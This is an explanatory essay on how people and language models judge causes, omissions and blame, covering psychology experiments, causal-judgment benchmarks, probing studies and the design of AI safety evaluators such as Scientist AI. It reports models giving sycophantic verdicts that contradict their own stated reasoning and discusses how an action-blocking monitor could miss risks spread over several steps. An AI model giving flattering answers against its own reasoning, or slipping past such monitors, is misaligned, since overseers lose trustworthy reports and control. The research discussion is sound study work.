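People may call an omission a lesser cause and still want to punish it. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with real money and 580 participants. In the main experiment, 210 people played a game in groups of five. In one version, a player can press a red button to gain 40 units of experimental currency, which costs a victim 120. Two other players can each press a green button to restore the victim's money, which costs them 40 in total. If neither does, a bystander can propose fines for the person who pressed red and for those who didn't press green, and the victim accepts or rejects the proposal. Fines also cost the bystander and the victim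 money. In the other version, the victim loses money only if two people press red and one doesn't press green.

| Fines the bystander proposed | One action, two omissions | Two actions, one omission |
|---|---|---|
| For actions only | 15% | 11% |
| For omissions only | 5% | 5% |
| For both | 35% | 36% |
| For neither | 45% | 48% |

Bystanders punished harmful actions more than failures to help, but those who punished anyone usually punished both. The researchers were surprised by how often bystanders fined people who hadn't helped, since few laws require people to help a stranger. One reason may be that everyone could see who had refused, whereas outside the laboratory it is often hard to prove that someone could have helped and chose not to. Other researchers have found that people condemn omissions more when the omission leaves a physical trace.

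Handfield and colleagues also suspected that people punish actions rather than failures to act because it is cheaper. If someone drops litter on a beach, there is one litterer to fine but perhaps fifty people who walked past. In the game, bystanders spent slightly less on punishing each person who shared a role with another, but this effect was about half as large as their preference for punishing actions.

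Participants' views about fairness better predicted how they punished. About half thought it fairer to punish the harmful action than the omission, 30% thought the two equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. The researchers estimated that someone with the strongest possible view that punishing actions is fairer would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an action than an omission, compared with 0.6 for someone who thought the two equally fair. Participants gave these views after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

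In a follow-up, 138 people played in groups of six, each with two potential actors and two potential omitters, and rated whether each kind of behaviour was "one of the causes" of the loss. Average agreement was 5.3 out of 7 for pressing red and 4.4 for not pressing green. If people punish actions more than omissions because they see actions as more causal, as Cushman and Young's work suggests, the groups with the largest gap in causal ratings should also have had the largest gap in fines. The correlation was positive but weak (0.21) and not statistically significant, though with only 23 groups the experiment could easily have missed a real connection. The harmful action always came before the omission in these games, so the results don't show how people would treat an omission that comes first, such as a missed vaccination before someone else spreads the disease.

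## Do language models judge causes and blame as people do?

A language model trained on descriptions of the pen experiment could correctly predict that most people will call Professor Smith the cause of the shortage. When asked who caused it, the same model might still name both the professor and the assistant, because the receptionist would have had a pen if either had not taken one. A model that names only the professor might be repeating a published result, without giving any weight to broken rules in stories it has never seen. Predicting people's verdict, giving that verdict when not asked for a prediction, and reaching it for the same reasons as people are separate abilities, and a single score for agreement with people can fail to distinguish them.

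### Testing models on the psychologists' stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on stories that psychologists had already used in experiments on people. It used 144 stories about causation from 20 papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four others, and 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about each. In one causal story, a computer usually crashes if two employees log in at once. Company policy reserves it for Lauren in the mornings, but one morning both Lauren and Jane log in, and it crashes. Of the 25 people, 92% said that Jane caused the crash.

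Nie and colleagues counted the human verdict as "yes" when more than 60% of people answered yes, "no" when fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. Of the models tested, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, but on only 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the dilemmas. The three verdicts were about equally common among the causal stories, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Among the dilemmas, 29 of 62 were ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have beaten GPT-4 with 47%.

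The scoring probably exaggerates the disagreement between models and people. If the public divides evenly on a story, a sample of 25 will often be about 10 points off, which is the distance from 50% to the edge of the ambiguous band. A different 25 people would probably have changed the verdict on many stories. But leaving out the ambiguous stories doesn't improve the models' results much. Given one causal story where people said yes and one where they said no, GPT-4 ranked the first higher only about 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

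The stories also let Nie and colleagues estimate what moved the answers. Two specialists labelled each causal story for six factors, including whether the case was both-needed or either-suffices, whether the event in question was abnormal, and whether the norm was prescriptive or statistical. The weight of a factor is the difference between two averages. For abnormality:

weight = average chance of "yes" when the event is abnormal − average chance of "yes" when it is normal

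For people, this was about 25 percentage points. The smallest models gave abnormality no extra weight, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave it more than people did. People were also more likely to say yes when the norm was a rule. Claude v1 was too, while ChatGPT was less likely to, even though the two models agreed with people on nearly the same share of the causal stories (36.1% and 35.4%).

These weights are rougher estimates than an experiment would give, because nobody assigned the factors to stories at random, and stories with an abnormal event may differ from those without one in many other ways. The average also combines cases where both causes were needed with cases where either was enough. Abnormality can have opposite effects in the two, so a model could match the 25-point average without reproducing the effect in each kind of case.

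GPT-4's disagreements with people don't seem to come from misreading the stories. Nie and colleagues read its explanations for ten causal stories on which it differed from people, and all ten explanations had the facts right. For text-curie-001, a much smaller model, eight of ten explanations got the facts wrong.

### What counts as the right answer?

BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of difficult tasks for language models, includes a causal task that asks how a typical person would answer, according to the task description reproduced in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). A model can therefore lose marks even when it reasons correctly about which events the outcome depended on. In the computer story, Lauren's login passes the but-for test, as Jane's does. If most people still deny that Lauren caused the crash, a model that calls her a cause gets the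 question wrong.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused 142 of the stories that Nie and colleagues collected. Models had to give the answer most people would give, or "ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. The test also included 58 new questions about necessary and sufficient causes, which have a logical answer. The best models scored 54.5% overall, while random answers would score 38%. Training a model to reason at length before answering made almost no difference. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained this way, scored 54%, the same as GPT-4o, even though it scored 90% at counting objects in a long list and GPT-4o scored only 6.5%. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

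Gemini 2.0 Flash got 71% of the logical questions right but only 45% of those about human verdicts. It missed 10 of the 48 stories where people said yes, 24 of the 49 where they said no, and 44 of the 45 where they were split. Without the split stories, its score on human verdicts is about 65%. So it rarely predicted that people would disagree, and it called too many things causes. We would expect the second error from but-for reasoning in both-needed cases.

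Gemini's one correct answer on a story that divided people appears to have been lucky. In that story, an either-suffices version of the motion-detector case, 15 of 25 people said that Billy caused the detector to go off. Gemini answered "ambiguous" on the grounds that the detector would have gone off without Billy, so nobody could definitively say that he caused it. That is a reason to doubt that Billy was a cause, but the question was whether people would disagree.

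It can also be hard to tell what people's verdict would be. In one version of the Alice and Zoe story, Zoe breaks company policy by logging in, and the computer deletes some dangerous spam. Gemini said that Alice caused the deletion. Kazemi and colleagues discuss this reply as a failure to see that people tend to name the rule-breaker, but their own answer key lists "yes" as correct. The discussion and the answer key could both reflect how people judge. Reuter and colleagues' participants could choose between the two women, and most named Zoe alone. People who are asked only whether Alice caused the deletion may be more willing to say yes.

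Zhang and colleagues turned the psychologists' findings into an explicit procedure. They started with 133 stories from BIG-Bench Hard, made 30 more by asking about a different event, and had GPT-4o rewrite most of these into 930 new stories with the same underlying events and the same answers. For each event, they recorded whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone did it knowing the likely result. Their procedure for deciding whether an event counts as "the cause" is roughly this:

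1. If the event was not a cause under a formal definition that extends the but-for test, answer no.
2. If it was both necessary and sufficient, answer yes.
3. If it was one of several sufficient events, answer yes if it came first. If they happened together, compare how responsible each was, based on broken norms and intentions.
4. If the outcome needed other events too, answer yes if this one broke a norm or was intentional. Otherwise, answer yes only if its timing makes it stand out.

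But-for reasoning alone fails at the fourth step, because every event the outcome needed would count as a cause. The procedure also doesn't always match the experiments. In either-suffices cases, it would presumably favour the rule-breaker as the cause, whereas Icard and colleagues found that people gave him lower causal ratings. One of the benchmark's stories is very close to Henne and colleagues' case of the unoiled machine, except that Kate notices Janet's omission. The answer key lists Kate's own omission as the cause of the breakdown, although only 21% of Henne and colleagues' participants said it was when oiling the machine wasn't her job. Kate's noticing may have changed people's judgments, but the difference is a reason for caution about verdicts that come from a rule.

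| Test | Correct answer | Models' scores | People's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, causal stories | Verdict of 25 people, or "ambiguous" | 31% to 43% | None given |
| BIG-Bench Hard, causal task | What a typical person would say | 62% to 69% | 70% on average, 100% for the best person |
| Kazemi and colleagues, causal task | Verdict of 25 people or "ambiguous", plus logical questions | 37% to 54.5% | None given |
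| Zhang and colleagues | Human verdicts, extended to rewritten stories | 55% to 65% | 66% on average for four people |

(The BIG-Bench Hard scores for models come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of six models without special instructions.)

People score so low on these tests because the answer key counts a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous verdict, and nobody can reliably side with a narrow majority. A model's score of 65% on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is therefore better than it sounds, because an individual person agrees with the key about as often.

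The difficulty seems specific to causation. BIG-Bench Hard's causal task also includes questions about whether someone acted intentionally. GPT-4o got 85% of these right, but only 55% of the questions about causation.

When Zhang and colleagues had models fill in the facts about each event and let the procedure choose the answer, GPT-4's score on their benchmark rose from 64% to 72% and DeepSeek-R1's from 57% to 70%. The models noticed broken norms and intentions in the stories, but the procedure supplied the human-like part of the judgment, and Zhang and colleagues had used the same procedure to check the answer key. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models had started to judge as people do.

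### Responsibility and blame

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues asked 32 models, including newer ones, how responsible someone was for a bad outcome and how much blame she deserved. They treat blame as the more demanding judgment because a person can be responsible for an outcome and still have a good excuse.

In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows but chooses that building anyway, and the soldier who fires also knows. The model has to rate each person's responsibility as none, low, medium or high, and then rate their blame on the same scale. Other stories come from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. There are 7,639 questions in total,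 in Chinese and English.

Grok-4.3 did best, choosing the same level as the human raters 58% of the time. Yu and colleagues also checked whether models ranked the people within a story in the same order as the raters did, and Grok's average correlation was .63. Most models matched the raters' exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but matched their ranking of people better for blame. Among the 23 open models, larger ones agreed with the raters more, though larger models also tend to be trained differently.

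Two psychology experts supplied the "human" answers. They agreed 86.8% of the time, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which they agreed. The best model scored 58% on those questions, which is a substantial gap because the filter should have removed the hardest ones. But the experts may have learned the theories that guided the writing of the stories, and ordinary readers might agree with them less. The scores also average four ways of prompting each model, so a model could score higher with its best prompting method.

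### Where models and people make different mistakes

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) found in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* that language models often don't make the mistakes people make, which suggests that models haven't simply absorbed human habits from human writing. They gave more than 20 models the same problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. These problems test causal inference rather than causal selection, so the answers are probabilities.

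Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet, and that they occur independently. If the lawn is wet and you learn that it rained, you should think it less likely that the sprinkler was on, because the rain already accounts for the water. Statisticians call this explaining away. Dettki and colleagues measured it as the chance of one cause when the other is absent minus its chance when the other is present, given that the effect occurred. The difference was only about 0.1 for people and much larger for most models. Unlike most models, people also tended to think that one cause made the other more or less likely before they knew whether the effect had occurred, although the instructions said the causes were independent.

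Dettki and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to each model's answers and to the students'. When both causes are present, it is:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are how often each cause produces the effect by itself, and b is how often something unmentioned does. Most models' answers implied high values of m₁ and m₂ and a low b, meaning that the stated causes usually produce the effect and other causes rarely do. People's answers allowed more for other causes, which isn't obviously a mistake, since a neighbour with a hose can also wet a lawn and the instructions didn't say to ignore such things.

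Rank correlations between human and model answers still reached about .85, so models' answers can correlate strongly with people's even when the models reason quite differently. When Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant text to the problems, many models did worse, but asking them to reason step by step reversed most of the decline.

Models can do much worse when they have to work out the causal relation themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which a treatment made no difference. For example, 40% of patients recovered with the treatment and 40% without it. The models then rated the treatment's effectiveness on a scale where 0 meant it didn't work and 100 was the maximum. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini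 never gave a zero, and even Gemini did so only about a fifth of the time.

People make the same error, and the study had no human participants for comparison, so this result does not show that the models differ from people. The models date from 2024 and were not told to reason step by step, and a model may avoid the extreme end of a scale for reasons unrelated to causation. Still, an evaluator that reads incident logs would face this kind of problem more often than one in which the causes are already stated.

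Some human tendencies seem to be stronger in models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show stronger cognitive biases in moral decisions than people do, including omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to an equally harmful action. Nie and colleagues had similarly noticed, in their small set of explanations, that larger models tended to recommend doing nothing in a dilemma, even when acting would have saved more people. A model that learns during training to avoid causing harm could easily acquire this habit, but neither finding establishes where it comes from.

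In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested what makes models more willing to break a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang's leader. They varied such dilemmas by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the reader's relatives. They gave these versions to 22 models and 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people.

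All three changes made people and nearly all models more willing to break the rule. Family ties had the largest effect on people (12 percentage points), followed by suffering (11) and consequences (8). Consequences had the largest effect on most models. The order of the effects therefore differs, but the results don't show that models react more strongly to consequences than people do, because most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points. With only 20 dilemmas, the human order is also uncertain.

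A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether it responded to changes in them as people did. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but when the stories were made more emotional, the shifts in its judgments correlated with people's at .61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only .20. These correlations rest on very few stories, but they suggest that a model can match people's verdicts without responding to the same details.

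All such comparisons depend on how researchers word the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments, and they concluded that earlier findings about those judgments do not hold up. A study that asks each question in only one form may be measuring a preference for a label. To address this problem, Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three forms and two orders and averaged the answers.

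### Do models have the same reasons?

A language model may identify a broken rule in a story without weighing it as people do. Nie and colleagues found that one GPT-3.5 model, after seeing a few examples, labeled the causal factors in a story with 85.5% accuracy, but its verdicts matched people's on only 38% of the causal stories.

Conversely, a model can score well in a way its designers did not intend. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each recorded fact contributed to getting the final answer right. GPT-4 had the highest score with their procedure, but it seemed to rely heavily on whether an event was necessary for the outcome and to make little use of the broader formal definition of a cause, which they suspect was a shortcut. Of the models they analysed, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of Qwen2.5 used the facts roughly as the procedure requires.

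Yu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside five small open models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers trained separate simple classifiers, called probes, to read from these numbers whether the person in a story acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. For intention and duty, the probes were nearly 90% accurate in the larger models, compared with 50% by chance. They were less accurate for foresight.

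A model might represent a person's intention and never use it, so Yu and colleagues also changed the hidden states to see whether the verdict changed:

new state = h + ηαv

Here h is the original state, v is the direction the probe associates with a factor such as intention, and α is the size of the push. η is +1 to strengthen the signal and −1 to weaken it. The researchers first removed most of what v shared with the other four directions. If the model uses intention as people do, strengthening the signal should raise the blame rating, and weakening it should lower the rating. To pass, the push had to move the rating in the expected direction on clearly more than half of the questions, compared with no push, with a push in a random direction, and with a push from a probe trained on scrambled labels.

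The effects were most common a little past the middle of the network, where 33 of the 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgment passed. Intention and duty passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, while the ability to prevent the outcome rarely did. This is good evidence that small models use some of the considerations that people use, and in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether they give them the same weight. The largest of the five has about 8 billion parameters, so the most capable models could work differently.

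A model's written reasoning may not support its verdict. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes models that correctly explain why a causal claim fails, such as that sicker patients were more likely to get the treatment, and then label the claim valid. This was especially common when the user pressed for the opposite answer. GPT-5.2 instead hedged too often. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, it answered "conditional" 92% of the time, and it rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. When a second system sent back answers that did not follow from the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.2 hedged less and its answers improved. Chang scored the models against experts' answers, not ordinary people's verdicts, but the finding matters for both. If a model writes that it blamed Jane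 "because she broke the policy," the reader can't assume that this reason produced the verdict.

The psychologists' own method would test for the norm effect more directly. An experimenter could give a model Güver and Kneer's trash-bag story in separate conversations, each with no rule, the relevant rule or the rule about the sailor's knot. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, it can take the place of every participant in a between-subjects design. The experimenter could then show it two versions side by side.

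The knot version of the story is the most useful because it can distinguish three ways a model might judge. A model that applies the but-for test should give Mark the same rating under every rule. One that imitates people who read a single story should rate him higher when he ties the wrong knot. One that imitates people who compare the stories side by side should give ratings that depend on the relevant rule but not on the knot. Asking the model separately for its own verdict and for its prediction of most people's verdict would show whether the two differ. Using new stories with the same structure would make it harder for the model to rely on published results.

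## Should an AI evaluator reproduce these judgments or correct them?

Even if developers could build both an evaluator that judges as people do and one that applies only the but-for test, they would still have to choose between them. Reproducing human judgments means giving the verdict most people would give, including when rules or the rarity of an event influence it. Correcting them means departing from that verdict where it rests on a mistake.

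A company uses two AI agents to look after its customer database. Agent A has instructions to back up the database every night, but one night it doesn't. The next morning, agent B moves the records to a new system, which it has permission to do, and the move corrupts them. The company could have restored the records from a backup, and they would not have been corrupted if B had not moved them, so A's skipped backup and B's move are both but-for causes of the loss.

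The necessity-sufficiency model gives A and B very different scores. Suppose people imagine the skipped backup with a probability of 0.1, because it breaks a rule, and the migration with a probability of 0.9. A then scores 0.99 and B scores 0.19. If the migration had also broken a rule, both would have scored 0.91, so B's violation would have slightly lowered A's score.

Now suppose that either act alone would have lost the data. The old disk was about to fail, so the company needed the backup, and the migration would have wiped any backup. A's score drops to 0.1 and B's rises to 0.9. An evaluator that followed the formula would name the permitted migration as the main cause and assign little causation to the agent that broke the rule. People might disagree, since Sytsma could not reproduce deflation when participants rated both parties.

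Suppose that, in the first version, skipping backups becomes common, so p rises from 0.1 to 0.9. On the effect-size model (with s = 0), A's score falls from about 0.94 to 0.69. If p and q are also the real frequencies of two independent events, the company now loses data 81% of the time instead of 9%. The skipped backup gets a lower causal score even though skipping has become a much bigger problem. It isn't clear that people would lower their ratings too. In Sytsma and colleagues' pen stories, what others usually did had no detectable effect, and a person's own habit raised the rating. An evaluator built on this formula could therefore depart from people's judgments without improving on them.

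### The case for reproducing them

People write rules for other people, so someone who tells an agent not to cause harm presumably means "cause" and "harm" in the ordinary sense. An evaluator that used a technical sense would enforce a different instruction. Lawmakers and judges rely on ordinary meaning too. Beckers and colleagues point out that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. Güver and Kneer quote the British judge Lord Wright, who wanted causation understood as "the man in the street" would understand it. They also cite *Burrage v. United States* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court appealed to "the common understanding of causation".

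But ordinary meaning settles less than this suggests. In *Burrage*, the Court decided that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, but people in the experiments often refuse to call an event the cause even when the outcome would not have happened without it.

"Harm" is no clearer, and people consulted about the AI Act had asked for a definition of it. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Handing control to the driver, Bob, could take ten seconds, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. A collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob still says the car harmed him, because he thinks he could have swerved around the obstacle if it had alerted him. He and the manufacturer can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether to compare it with the collision or with the swerve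 Bob thinks he could have made.

People's judgments also may not always reflect what they mean by the words they use. For example, a manager who tells an agent not to harm customers wouldn't want the agent's harm score to rise because it had also misnamed a file.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people's causal judgments are useful because singling out the norm violation directs attention to what should be changed. A student who fails a test would have done better if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only her drinking is worth changing.

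They give a separate reason for each kind of norm. When an event is unusual, we want a remedy that will also work next time. If a reviewer rejects a paper for using "and" more than three times on a page, it makes more sense to avoid that reviewer than to write every paper without "and". When someone does wrong, it is better to stop the wrongdoing, so the professor should stop taking pens rather than the assistant go without. When something departs from its design, remedies other than restoring the design may disrupt something else. Suppose Lauren has the job of oiling a factory's machines and forgets. If Jane does it instead, her own work may suffer, and the two will have to coordinate from then on. People given this story also saw Lauren as the cause of the breakdown, with average agreement of 3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.37 for Jane.

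This reasoning works well for the lost database. Enforcing backups would protect the company against failed disks as well as bad migrations, while banning migrations would mostly stop useful work.

Still, Hitchcock and Knobe accept that people's criteria will not always pick out the best remedy, and those criteria ignore how much work a remedy takes. The easiest remedy here may be to make the migration tool refuse to run without a recent backup, which changes B's normal behaviour instead of A's abnormal behaviour. Hitchcock and Knobe's reasons can also conflict. Once agents skip nine backups in ten, the reason about unusual events favours adapting to skipped backups, while the reason about wrongdoing favours enforcing the backup rule.

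The moral reason also applies only when breaking the rule is actually bad. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a company whose rich and corrupt owners sell expensive dolls, and suggest that its employees might do nothing morally wrong by breaking its efficiency rules. An evaluator that always singled out the rule-breaker would support bad rules as readily as good ones. The biggest limitation, which Hitchcock and Knobe acknowledge, is that nobody needs this concept of a cause for prediction, because someone who knows how events depend on one another can already work out what will happen. Their argument therefore supports using causal selection to decide what to fix, but not to estimate risk.

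### What courts do

If courts already reason this way, an evaluator that did the same would fit existing practice. To win damages for negligence in the United States, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant's act was the "proximate cause" of the injury, a stricter requirement than the but-for test. Legal scholars have long disputed whether judges decide this as a question of fact or use it to disguise a moral judgment. Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), argue that proximate cause is mostly the ordinary concept of a cause. On their account, judges first consider how wrong the act was, which influences whether they see it as the cause and therefore whether they hold the person liable. The reasoning isn't circular, because judging how wrong an act was is different from judging who should pay for the injury.

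In *Henningsen v. Markowitz* (1928), a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy. The boy's mother told him to return it, but the shopkeeper refused to take it back, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and a shot aimed at a paper target blinded a younger child in one eye. The court held the shopkeeper liable. The seller in the 1870 gunpowder case escaped liability because the child's mother and aunt had been negligent, whereas the mother in *Henningsen* had behaved reasonably well.

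How badly a second person behaves matters in other cases too. After a driver broke someone's hip and a doctor treated it carelessly, a court held that the doctor's negligence did not supersede the driver's. But when a surgeon confused a railway worker with another hernia patient and operated on the wrong side, a court held that the surgeon's mistake superseded the railway's negligence.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks courts make a mistake when they let culpability influence their judgments of causation. They have already considered how wrong the act was in deciding whether the defendant breached a duty, so they count it twice. Knobe and Shapiro reply that wrongness affects which contributing event people select, not how much the event physically contributed. That explains how a moral judgment could be relevant, but it doesn't remove the risk of double counting. An evaluator that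 raised A's causal score because of the missed backup, and then added a penalty for breaking the rule, would count one violation twice.

Courts also depart from ordinary judgments. New York once limited liability for a negligently started fire to the first building it burned, because paying for a whole town seemed too great a burden. When a negligent fire joins an innocent one and either alone would have caused the damage, deflation would lead people to favour the innocent fire as the cause. A Wisconsin court reached a similar result in 1898 when it declined to hold a railway liable, but most American courts would hold the wrongdoer liable, partly to deter others. Some scholars doubt that a single concept is involved. *Proximate Cause Decoded*, for example, argues that proximate cause is two doctrines.

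Knobe and Shapiro's explanation of why normality should matter in law also fits an AI evaluator poorly. They argue that a driver should leave room in case the car in front brakes suddenly, but doesn't have to bulletproof her car, because it would be unfair to make her guard against other people's serious crimes. They make an exception for people with a duty to protect something, so someone entrusted with jewels has to consider theft. An AI evaluator is in much the same position. When it checks B's migration, it has to consider that somebody may have skipped the backup, even though that would be improper.

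### The case for correcting them

The simplest argument for correcting people's judgments is that irrelevant facts can influence them. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, people rated a man as more of a cause of a fire when he had used the wrong colour of trash bag. Courts are supposed to ignore violations unconnected to the harm, so even the appeal to legal practice doesn't support reproducing this effect. If A had also saved its log files in a forbidden format, that alone should not raise anyone's estimate of the harm.

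A broken rule can be evidence of risk, though, because an agent that ignores instructions about log files may also be ignoring instructions about backups. Developers can use past records to check whether such a link exists. If agents that use the wrong format are involved in no more losses than other agents, the evaluator should ignore the format when it estimates risk.

The trash-bag experiments showed that knowing the outcome also distorts people's judgments of what was foreseeable. People who label incident reports to train an evaluator already know how each incident ended.

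An AI evaluator that checks millions of actions could repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas a human reviewer's mistakes affect only the cases she handles. Hiring more people to label the data wouldn't solve this, because averaging their answers removes individual errors but keeps the ones they share. Experts may not be much better. Güver and Kneer cite studies in which legal professionals showed hindsight bias and let outcomes influence their judgments of a defendant's state of mind. Agents trained on a biased evaluator's scores might also learn to obey trivial rules, which would lower their harm scores without making them safer.

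Correcting people's judgments is difficult because someone has to decide which influences are mistakes. A developer who removed every effect of rules would also remove the effect of relevant rules, an effect that most of Güver and Kneer's participants kept when they saw two cases side by side. An evaluator that used only the but-for test would report that A and B both caused the loss, which is true but doesn't help the company decide what to do about it.

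### Before the act

An evaluator may have to forecast what will happen if an act goes ahead, or judge afterwards who was responsible for the result. The arguments apply differently to these two jobs.

Suppose B asks to run the migration and the evaluator knows that A skipped the backup. Running it would raise the chance that the company loses its records from 0% to 100%, but B's human-like score is only 0.19. An evaluator that used this score to decide what to block would let the migration run and miss the last chance to save the records.

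The table compares each act's effect on the chance of loss with its causal score. It assumes that when A proposed skipping the backup, the evaluator thought there was a 90% chance that B would run the migration.

| Structure | Act | Rise in the chance of loss | Rule broken | Necessity-sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | A skips the backup | 90 points | Yes | 0.99 |
| | B then runs the migration | 100 points | No | 0.19 |
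| Either-suffices | A skips the backup | 10 points | Yes | 0.10 |
| | B then runs the migration | 0 points | No | 0.90 |

B gets the low score when its act makes all the difference and the high score when its act makes none.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an evaluator called Scientist AI that would make forecasts of this kind. Their later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explains how a predictor meant to have no goals of its own should treat what people write. Its training data would record most sentences as things that somebody said. An incident report that blames A would become "the engineer wrote that agent A caused the loss", which the predictor could use as evidence without assuming that A caused the loss. It could then forecast separately that people will blame A and that the data will be lost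 if B goes ahead. The paper gives requirements for recording data this way but not yet a finished method.

The predictor would still need a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a normative choice and leave it to the designers, who have to specify a harmful event in words. If the designers write "the company permanently loses customer records", the forecast doesn't depend on who broke a rule. But if they write "an agent harms the company", the predictor has to interpret "harms", and whatever influences how people use that word could affect the forecast again. Under the 2025 proposal, the system would issue a warning if an action might plausibly lead to harm under any reasonable interpretation. This is cautious, but it would probably also stop more harmless actions.

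Designers also have to decide whether to measure the total risk of harm or how much an action raises that risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives an example in which the predictor calculates the total probability of reaching a harmful state. In the either-suffices version of the database case, the loss is already certain when B asks to run the migration, so a limit on total risk would block B, but a limit on the increase in risk would not.

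The causal measure in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives yet another answer. It is the probability of harm under the proposed action, counting only the situations in which the baseline action would have avoided harm. For A, the baseline is making the backup. In the either-suffices case, a backup saves the data only if B doesn't run the migration, and in that situation skipping the backup makes the loss certain. A therefore scores 100%, although skipping the backup raises the overall chance of loss by only 10 percentage points.

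*Safety from Honesty* measures changes in risk in log-odds rather than percentage points. On that scale, raising a risk from 1% to 25% counts the same as raising it from 75% to 99% (about 3.5 units), while raising it from 25% to 50% counts for 1.1. Ryazanov and colleagues' participants thought a plan was more harmful when it raised a risk from 75% to 100% than when it raised one from 0% to 25%. The measure would therefore differ from people's judgments even when nobody had broken a rule.

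Blocking the database migration is the dangerous choice if the old disk is about to fail and the migration works properly, but Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe option. The evaluator could also approve each of several steps that together cause a loss. If B ran migrations on only one day in a hundred, skipping one backup would add one percentage point of risk, which might be below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such risks could add up, and say that designers must check for this separately.

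Henne and colleagues found that broken rules affect which event people say "will cause" an outcome. Anyone who collects human forecasts to train an evaluator should therefore ask how likely the loss is, rather than what will cause it, and ask before the labellers know whether it happened.

### After the act

Richens and colleagues define harm separately for assessments made before and after the outcome is known, and their example shows how much knowing the outcome should matter. The treatment kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm beforehand is 0.1. This rises to 0.5 if the patient dies, because he had a 50% chance of recovering without treatment, and falls to 0 if he recovers. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, the same as the forecast.

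It is therefore correct to revise an estimate of harm once we know that the patient died. But concluding that the doctor should have expected a harm of 0.5 would be hindsight bias, because she could only have known the 0.1. An evaluator can help by storing its forecasts, so that nobody has to guess afterwards what was foreseeable. For example, it might record that skipping the backup raised the chance of loss by 90 percentage points.

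An evaluator is much more justified in considering rules when it assigns responsibility. A had instructions to make the backup, and B had permission to run the migration. A company deciding which agent to retrain has good reason to treat them differently, even though both acts were necessary for the loss.

### Who combines the results?

As a middle position, the evaluator could report three things separately: how much the act changes the chance of harm, which norm it breaks, and what most people would say caused the result. The law already treats breach of duty, causation and liability as separate questions. Knobe and Shapiro discuss a husband who drives drunk and injures his wife. Under the old rule against lawsuits within a family, she could not recover damages from him, but no judge would have concluded that he hadn't caused her injuries.

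Separate reports make it harder to count a violation twice without noticing. But if a human reviewer then decides what to do with them, whether a rule was broken may still influence her as it influences other people. She might approve B's migration because it breaks no rule, or overestimate the danger of a harmless act because it breaks one. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiments with silly rules give good reason to expect it.

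Software could combine the reports instead, but then people have to choose its settings. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate deployment layer compares them with preset safety thresholds before allowing the patch. Richens and colleagues show how a weight for harm would work:

adjusted value = expected welfare − λ × expected harm

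Suppose one treatment saves 80 patients in 100 and harms nobody, while another saves 85 but harms 10 who would have lived without it. If λ is the weight given to harm, the second treatment is worth 0.85 − 0.1λ, which is more than the first's 0.80 only if λ is below 0.5. Writing down λ lets a hospital's staff see what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle who should choose its value.

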